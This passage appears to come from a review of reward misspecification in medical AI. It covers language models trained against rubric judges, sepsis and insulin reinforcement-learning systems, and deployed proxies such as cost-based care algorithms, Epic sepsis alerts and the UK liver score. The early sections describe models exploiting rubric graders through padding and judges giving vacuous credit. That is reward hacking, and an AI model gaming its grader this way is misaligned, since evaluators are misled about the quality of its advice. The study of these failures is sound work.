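ProRubric's appropriateness score was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 33% of comparisons, and another preferred it in 80%.

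A simpler method did better on appropriateness. The researchers trained a model to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. The model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. Choosing the best of six ordinary answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than training against it for hundreds of rounds. However, the model's score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points.

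### Paying only for content that is there

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained a model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, so the problem can occur with physician-written rubrics as well as machine-written ones.

One cause was vacuous credit, Fan and Yoon's term for credit given for content that is entirely missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The model's response includes only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

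To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. These figures would be too high if GPT-5.5 missed some of the required content, but they are large enough to suggest that much of the credit did not depend on the content it was meant to reward.

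In their remedy, the judge gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1: whether it meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives extra reward if a small model can answer questions about the case using only that answer.

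On the hardest HealthBench questions, one model's accuracy score rose from 10.6% with ordinary rubric training to 13.0%, and another's rose from 7.2% to 10.3%. Removing the evidence checks lowered the first model's score by 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so differences this small could partly be due to chance.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a reward for leaving things out. They treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. Precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines them into an F1 score, the measure Yu and colleagues used for testing policies:

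reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 80% recall and 20% precision earns 0.32, while one with 60% of each earns 0.60. A plain average would put them much closer together, at 0.50 and 0.60. These are the results on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original model | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
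| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Ordinary reward plus two criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training with the precision reward lowered recall by about three points and made answers less than half as long. On HealthBench, the judge preferred the resulting model to the original 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Adding two general criteria to the rubric hardly helped, probably because an answer could lose points on them and make up the difference on other criteria.

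The weakness of this remedy is that it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric's author forgot a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it would count as padding and lower the score. Under the ordinary reward, the same warning would not affect the score. A complete rubric is therefore more important under a precision reward.

### How far model judges can stand in for clinicians

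Language models did the grading in all these training experiments, so the results depend on how well those models reflect clinical judgement. Doctors don't always agree with each other. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, all three physicians chose the same answer for 55.2% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

Good models come close to doctors at judging single criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 60,896 physician labels from HealthBench. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. Both scored 0.65 on emergency referrals, but on criteria about complex responses the model scored 0.45 and the physicians 0.57. In OpenAI's earlier evaluation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 overall.

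Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar check using about 3,200 labels from medical experts. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. By this measure, the strong verifier was as good as the panel checking it. The panel's members agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but this suggests that the models share some errors that doctors would not make. If so, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

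Judgements of overall quality are much less stable. Ryu and colleagues tested several versions of their method with two sets of instructions for the judge. The judge preferred one version to the original model 20.7% of the time under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They did not report the ordinary rubric reward under the second set, so its 3.1% may also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

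Model judges therefore seem good enough to check large numbers of specific criteria, but not to settle whether a trained model gives better medical advice. Even their accuracy on specific criteria may not hold for a trained model's answers, because the experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' check labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, which had never trained against these verifiers. Training pushes a model towards the answers its verifier misjudges, so doctors need to read answers from the trained model, starting with those on which judges with and without the rubric disagree.

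## Treatment models re-run with different rewards and reviewed case by case

Doctors can check a treatment model in a similar way, by following what it recommends for one patient hour by hour. Researchers can also retrain the model with a different reward and see whether its advice changes. Several groups have tried one of these checks on the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, or on similar systems.

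### A payoff table with two entries

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained their system on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston. The system sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. For every four hours of a stay, it chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The two entries in the payoff table were 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

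Using old records from 128 other hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the system's policy was worth 84.5 points per patient and the doctors' own treatment 56.9. If we ignore the discount factor, those scores would mean survival rates of about 92% and 78%. No patient in the study received treatment on the system's advice.

The two numbers have the same gaps as the antibiotic tool's table, though few doctors would object to them. A full recovery scores no higher than survival with lasting harm, and a drug's side effects have no penalty of their own. Survival is also a noisy measure of treatment quality. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

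Choosing when to measure the outcome is another value judgement. For their own survival-only reward, Xu and colleagues counted only deaths in intensive care, because a system has little control over what happens two months after a patient leaves. But under that rule, a patient who moves to a ward and dies the next day counts as a success.

Many designers add points during the stay for improvements in lactate or in the SOFA score for organ failure. Besides the lactate loophole described earlier, Xu and colleagues warn that a system can collect such points by keeping a patient stable without making them better. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not show a trained system holding back anyone's recovery. They found that combined rewards tended to track survival well but did badly on a measure of how much patients improved relative to the drugs they received.

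### Changing one thing at a time

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) measured how much a sepsis system's advice depends on its design. They trained a baseline version on the records of patients from a group of 7,956, then changed one feature at a time. The table shows how often each version recommended any dose of the two treatments.

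| | Any vasopressor | Any intravenous fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, in one-hour steps | 16% | 40% |
| Baseline system | 60% | 32% |
| Baseline with other random seeds | 52–73% | 25–39% |
| Different type of network | 77% | 39% |
| Past treatment left out of the patient's state | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Doctors, in four-hour steps | 26% | 49% |
| System with four-hour steps | 71% | 68% |

Leaving out past treatment had the largest effect in the table. Lu and colleagues explain that a patient who has already had a lot of fluid is less likely to benefit from more, and that doctors are less likely to give it. A system without data on earlier doses overestimates the benefit of the next one. Three earlier sepsis systems had left out this data.

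A random seed sets the numbers from which training starts and has no medical meaning. But changing it shifted the share of decisions that included a vasopressor by up to 21 percentage points, and the share with the highest dose ranged from 8% to 23%. The policies had similar estimated values, so the scores were no basis for choosing between them. Before attributing a change in advice to a new reward, researchers need to know how much the advice changes with a new seed.

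The effect of longer time steps is partly an artefact. A four-hour interval is more likely to contain a dose than a one-hour interval, so the doctors' vasopressor figure rises by 10 points and the system's by 11. But the system's fluid figure rises by 36 points, while the doctors' rises by only 9.

The baseline reward was the fall in the logarithm of a patient's odds of dying within 30 days, as estimated by a separate model. This scale contains a value judgement. Suppose one treatment leaves a patient with a certain 4% risk of death, while another leaves an equal chance of a 1% or a 10% risk. More patients die under the second treatment, 5.5% on average, but it scores 0.22 points higher. For patients whose risk is above 50%, the bias reverses, and the scale can favour a predictable result over one that saves more lives.

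This might help explain why the system treated the wrong patients aggressively. Among patients with a SOFA score below 5, it was at least five times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors, but it rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors often used. Lu and colleagues suspect the system did not properly account for how ill patients were, but they did not test the effect of the logarithm.

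They also tried rewards based on organ function at the end of the stay and on one-year survival, with a setting, C, that controlled the balance. These policies varied more between seeds and gave high fluid doses more often. With C at 100, the system chose the highest fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline and 10% for doctors.

At that setting, the printed formula looks faulty. A patient who survives the year scores log(1 + (24 − final SOFA score) ÷ 100), where 24 is the worst possible SOFA score. A patient who dies scores log(1 + the fraction of the year survived). The healthiest possible survivor therefore scores log 1.24, the same as a patient who dies after 88 days, and anyone who dies later in the year scores higher than every survivor. If the software used this formula, the 40% is weak evidence about long-term rewards in general.

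### Two patients' simulated stays

Lu and colleagues compared how often systems recommended each dose, which can't show whether a dose made sense for a particular patient. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and looked at individual cases. The system estimates how likely each next state is after each treatment, so it can simulate a patient's stay under its own recommendations. Ji and colleagues looked for states where the recommended treatment was unusually aggressive and for patients whose simulated outcomes were surprisingly good, then compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

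One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state no vasopressor and about 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open. The system recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

In the records, 161 patients in this state had received the usual treatment, and 148 survived. Only six had received the aggressive treatment the system preferred, and all six survived. The system had no way to account for the small sample. If the aggressive treatment were no better than the usual one, there would still be about a 60% chance of all six surviving.

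There were other cases like this. In the 100 states where the system's choice was rarest, doctors had chosen that treatment about six times per state and the most common treatment 155 times. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100.

The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, although fluid and vasopressors could not have treated the cancer. In this case Ji and colleagues did question the reward, because the doctors may already have been aiming for comfort while the system was optimising for survival.

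Several simulated stays also ended implausibly early, two of them within four hours. Ji and colleagues traced this partly to the original project's data preparation, which cut every record off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death at that point, as if the stay had ended there. The system has no information about how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it can't restrict these endings to step 20 and instead spreads them over the whole stay.

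Suppose that 100 patients stay in the same state for all 20 steps and none is ready to leave. The prepared data contain 100 endings in 2,000 steps, so the system learns that 5% of such patients leave at each step. In its simulations, 40% have left after ten steps.

The simulations also had patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors, when doctors would normally wean them off and watch them first. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. The cut-off at step 20 may have contributed, since some patients were still on the drugs then. The four-hour steps may also have contributed. The data kept only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug in the first hour looked the same as one still on it in the fourth.

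A doctor reviewing the payoff table could not have found any of these data problems, because +100 for survival is a sensible number. But the reward left the system vulnerable to them because it included no penalty for giving a vasopressor, so even a tiny, unreliable difference in estimated survival was enough for the system to recommend one.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, turned the AI Clinician's design into a public benchmark and excluded more of the rare treatments by raising the minimum number of observations from five to 20. The benchmark still seems to discharge patients early, as simulated stays under the doctors' policy average 9.2 steps, compared with 13.3 for real stays. Choosing treatments at random in the benchmark gives the same 78% survival as copying the doctors, partly because only treatments that doctors often used remain available. The best possible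 policy reaches 88%. Choudhary and colleagues say nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) changed the AI Clinician's reward. The team, which included some of the system's original developers, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four dangerous choices.

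| Situation | Dangerous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37% |

Researchers retrained the system with 30 points subtracted from its reward for each dangerous choice. In 984,269 decisions, doctors had made 21,489 dangerous choices. The original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

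The penalty therefore removed only about 6% of the original system's dangerous choices. Festor and colleagues arrived at the 30-point penalty by trial and error, looking for one large enough to change the policy. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so the penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, ignoring the discount. The system can be expected to still make a dangerous choice whenever it estimates a larger benefit than that, and Ji and colleagues had shown how unreliable such estimates can be. If the experts were sure that a choice was never justified, it would have been simpler to block it than to penalise it.

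Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and may have done so deliberately. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data. The study did not check whether patients did worse after a "dangerous" choice.

Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but the retrained system's score includes the new penalties, so we can't tell from the two figures whether survival changed. Scoring both policies with the original ±100 rewards would have been more informative. The estimates also look unrealistic. A score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and the doctors' score of 0 would mean that about half their patients died. The 90-day death rate in the original Boston data was 19%.

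The four penalties would not have applied to the advice for the bypass patient, since both recommended doses were below the maximum. Retraining made low-dose vasopressors more common, probably because two of the four penalties are for doing too little when blood pressure is low. Penalising a list of extremes can push a system towards moderate overtreatment if the list doesn't cover it.

### Insulin and the choice of a true goal

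Hospital records don't show what would have happened under different advice, but in a simulator researchers can train a system on one reward and measure the result with another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine flawed rewards in four settings, including a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the system received the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose.

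The diabetes system's reward measured health risk, mainly the danger of blood sugar falling too low. Pan and colleagues then judged the system by the expected cost of treatment, which they took as the true goal of a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so they must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented.

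Later experiments with the same simulator reversed the roles of health and cost. *Correlated Proxies* treats health risk as the true goal and uses a flawed reward that prioritises the cost of insulin. A system that spends more to keep a patient safer would therefore count as a failure in the 2022 experiment and a success in the later ones. Both versions show that optimising one goal can harm another, but simulation can't show which goal should come first.

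In Pan and colleagues' other settings, flawed rewards usually rose and fell with the true goal but still led systems away from it, so a strong correlation is not enough to show that a reward is safe. In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed abruptly once a network passed a certain size. A hospital that tested a small version of a tool could therefore get no warning about a larger one, although the diabetes system showed no such jump.

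*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tries to correct the cost-first insulin reward. The method collects judgements of whether a course of treatment from the trained system is better than one from a simple reference policy, then learns a correction to add to the original reward. The correction mostly lowers the score of whatever led to the worse course, so the parts of the reward that already work stay as they are. In the diabetes task, the method outperformed both the reference policy and the other repair methods tested.

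The answers came from the simulator's true reward, with some random noise, not from doctors. Each course contains 5,760 decisions, one every five minutes for 20 days, so a doctor would find it hard to compare two courses reliably. When the researchers trained on the repaired reward for much longer, the diabetes results eventually got worse again.

### Rewards written by language models

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that designing rewards is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in medicine. They want researchers to test rewards against shared benchmarks, publish them, and get credit for them as contributions in their own right. The problems in the sepsis studies support the case for publishing, because readers can spot a formula that favours late deaths over survival only if they can see it.

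Xu and colleagues propose to automate much of the work. In their method, medR, a language model chooses the measurements that matter for a disease, and clinicians check its choices and reasons. The language model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has this form:

points = discount factor × new health score − old health score − cost of the treatment given

The health score is higher when measurements are recent and close to normal. A time factor shrinks the score as the stay goes on, to discourage the system from keeping patients stable without improving them.

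There is no underlying survival reward for the first two terms to preserve, although they resemble the safe extra points of the shaping theorem. Apart from discounting and treatment penalties, a patient's total is the final health score minus the first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients start with the same score. One dies early, with measurements last rated 0.3 and a time factor of 0.9, for a final score of 0.27. The other recovers slowly and leaves with measurements rated 0.9, but the time factor has fallen to 0.2, so the final score is 0.18. The early death earns the higher total. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the time factor falls.

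A selection step offers some protection. Xu and colleagues compare each candidate reward's totals with what happened to real patients and look for a good balance among agreement with survival and stable organ function, reliance on recent measurements, and improvement with little treatment. For sepsis, the chosen reward's correlation with survival and stable organ function was 0.68, so it could still rank some patients badly.

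They then trained systems for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. These are the estimated scores, where higher is better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' own treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Measurements during the stay | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
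| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The advantage of medR is clear only for ventilation. For sepsis, its margin over a reward based on the SOFA score is within the uncertainty of the estimates, and for dialysis it scores almost the same as a reward based on survival alone. Xu and colleagues describe the sepsis result as 77.3% better than the doctors', but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 4.5% without changing any treatment.

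Xu and colleagues compared the policies using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the scores in the table measure how well each policy meets that reward's definition of good care, not survival rates. Doctors scored lowest, which could mean that they treat patients badly or that they were pursuing goals the reward leaves out.

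## Proxy objectives in clinical algorithms already in use

None of the retrained sepsis and insulin systems treated a real patient. But hospitals and health agencies already use simpler algorithms to decide who gets extra care, when staff should check for sepsis and who is offered a donated organ. Most of these algorithms have no payoff table. Instead, their developers choose a quantity to predict or a formula for ranking patients, which, like a reward, can be a poor proxy for the goal.

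### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to identify the patients who seem likely to need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one such algorithm at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They did not name the product, but ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum.

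The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The manufacturer had sensible reasons for choosing cost as the target. Sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

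Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get. They linked these to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

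The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally in forecasting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, with lower costs for specialists and surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Poverty, discrimination and mistrust of doctors could all contribute, and the study could not separate their effects.

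A more accurate cost forecast would not have helped. Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get to appointments and costs $9,000. A perfect forecast would still rank the first patient higher. Expanding the programme from the top 3% to the top 5% would admit more people but not change the ranking.

A badly weighted payoff table is easier to repair than the cost algorithm, because changing one number can be enough to correct the table's advice, as in the four-cell example. The cost algorithm predicted the wrong quantity, and no set of payoffs applied to its output can recover the information about illness that cost omits.

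### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target. The table shows what the top 3% of patients under each model accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
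| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed by only a few points in the costs and illnesses they captured, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. A developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have missed this.

In the study's simulation, removing the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no algorithm could have in advance. The 26.7% figure is therefore a more realistic guide to what a new target can achieve.

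Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In a test, a new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described adding the new target to the product as a goal for a future version.

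The study can't show who would have benefited most from the programme. The number of illnesses is also a proxy, since someone with six well-controlled illnesses may gain less from a nurse's help than someone with one uncontrolled illness. The count includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may understate how ill people are if they have poor access to care.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that a sample this small is enough to identify the least biased one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a target, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

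This criticism also applies to some newer audits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) examined a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients made more emergency visits than White patients with the same predicted use. The audit compared predictions with recorded visits, so it could not detect people who needed hospital care but never went.

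### Sepsis alerts and the treatment behind the label

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. To build such a model, a developer has to decide from old records which patients had sepsis, and those records largely reflect what doctors suspected and did.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list possible reasons for the poor results of the model's first version: it used antibiotics as a predictor, its developers had compared it against nonclinical labels of sepsis, and it did not carry over well to other hospitals. The clearest flaw is the use of antibiotics, because a doctor who has ordered them probably suspects an infection already. An alert that follows can therefore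 be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

Hospitals exposed these problems by comparing the alerts with their own records. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients or hospital visits, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

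*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that tested the first version of a sepsis prediction model. When the study kept only the scores from before treatment began, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

The definition of sepsis may also have affected the results. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found an AUROC of 0.63 using criteria from US quality reporting, and another that found 0.83 using diagnosis codes. The studies took place in different hospitals, so the definition may explain only part of the gap.

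In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

The new version's target is Sepsis-3, a standard research definition. A patient meets it if their SOFA score for organ failure rises by at least 2 points around the time of a suspected infection. In Wong and colleagues' study, an infection counted as suspected if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. The target still depends on treatment. If nobody treats a patient with sepsis for infection, that patient is labelled as not having sepsis, and the model learns to give similar patients low scores. A patient can also count as a case if they get unnecessary antibiotics while their kidneys fail for another reason.

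Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it does much more than detect treatment already under way.

False alarms remained common, with only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developing sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 points in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely use another health system's threshold.

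An alert in live use can also cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Suppose it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing because of heart disease. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as a success. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived. However, all four systems had previously used the first version's alerts, so this comparison would not reveal a distortion that both versions cause.

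### One set of scores, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the second version's scores from staff. They recorded scores for 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then checked them against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which the model was trained on; SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health agencies use for surveillance.

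| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The patients and scores are the same in every column. A hospital could report the highest AUROC by choosing SEP-1 or the fewest false alarms by choosing Sepsis-3, without changing the alert.

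Accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before a blood culture or antibiotic order. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Another measure of accuracy rose at the same time, probably because sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, so the two AUROCs are not strictly comparable.

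The last two rows of the table also depend on a hidden payoff. Dutta and colleagues calculated them at a threshold that balances sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases caught, against specificity, the share of other patients left unflagged. This is usually done by maximising the sum of the two. Under Sepsis-3, catching one more case raises sensitivity by 1/5,832 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/192,662, so a missed case counts as much as 33 false alarms. Under SEP-1, which has fewer cases, it counts as much as 83.

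Like Lin and colleagues' rewards, those ratios reflect how rare the condition is rather than how harmful a mistake would be. A hospital can correct this by choosing its own ratio and moving the threshold, but that would not help patients whose sepsis went untreated and is therefore missing from the target.

Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, which makes the result hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. If the alert leads staff to record sepsis in another 50 patients with mild cases who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 13% although the same 20 people die.

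### The five-year limit in the UK liver score

In the United Kingdom, a public body chose the objective for sharing out donated livers and published it. The Transplant Benefit Score, as NHS Blood and Transplant defines it, is:

score = estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list

Since March 2018, livers donated after brain death have generally gone first to the compatible patient with the highest benefit score. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared this rule with ranking by need, ranking by utility, and the system then in use, which was based on individual transplant units. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

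But the score ignores every year after the fifth. The following two patients are invented, and the numbers are years of expected survival.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Next five years, without | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.8** | **2.0** |
| Whole life, with transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Whole life, without | 6 | 3 |
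| **Gain over whole life** | **29** | **9** |

The score puts the older patient first, although the younger one would gain 20 more years. In effect, the formula contains a payoff table that gives 1 point for each of the first five years and 0 for each later one. If each later year counted for more than about 6% of an early one, the younger patient would come first.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that, after the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, mortality became equal across the age range, and fewer people died after a short time on the waiting list. The website agediscrimination.info reports in *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The longer wait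 doesn't by itself prove unfairness, because the younger patients may have been less urgently ill.

Patient groups took up the issue when the scheme came under review. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) objects that the five-year cap underestimates the benefit for younger people and asks for more weight on later years. It also quotes research reporting that the score predicts more benefit for some older patients who aren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

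These two objections need different remedies. How much a later year should count is a value judgement, but survival records can help show whether older patients really gain more within five years. A longer horizon would not correct errors in those estimates, and the ranking may be unfair even if the estimates are right.

The estimates depend on technical choices. The original model of survival on the waiting list used 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* paper reports that officials got unexpected results when they tried to update the model. They then looked at how the choice of baseline year affected the score, and their advisory group agreed to replace the earliest year with the most recent period, 2013 to 2016.

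The closest thing to an official reply is *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), an evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who help run the scheme. They report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. They conclude that the scheme met its objectives, and say that signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage are still being investigated. According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant also said that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible.

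This defence relies on the scheme's own objective, which the patient groups are questioning. Deaths on the waiting list can fall even while younger patients lose decades of life. Short follow-up would miss such a loss. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's report on the first 90 months tracks survival for 90 days after a transplant, which helps spot failed operations but can't show how many years a patient gained.

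There are reasonable arguments for a cap. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, and counting every future year equally would move most older patients to the bottom of the list. Giving later years a small weight would be a compromise, but somebody would still have to choose the weight. Researchers can use national records to see how any choice would reorder the list, but not to determine which order is fair. Before-and-after comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the score from other changes in care.

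### Heart transplants and treatments that raise priority

In the US heart transplant system, a patient's priority depends partly on which treatment the doctor chooses. Doctors have no such control over a patient's age, which affects their liver score.

Before October 2018, the United States sorted heart transplant candidates into three broad tiers, with most in the top tier. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* describes how the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, then tried to identify the most urgent cases by the type and duration of mechanical support. Patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, moved up in priority, as did patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart. Stable patients with a long-term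 implanted heart pump moved down.

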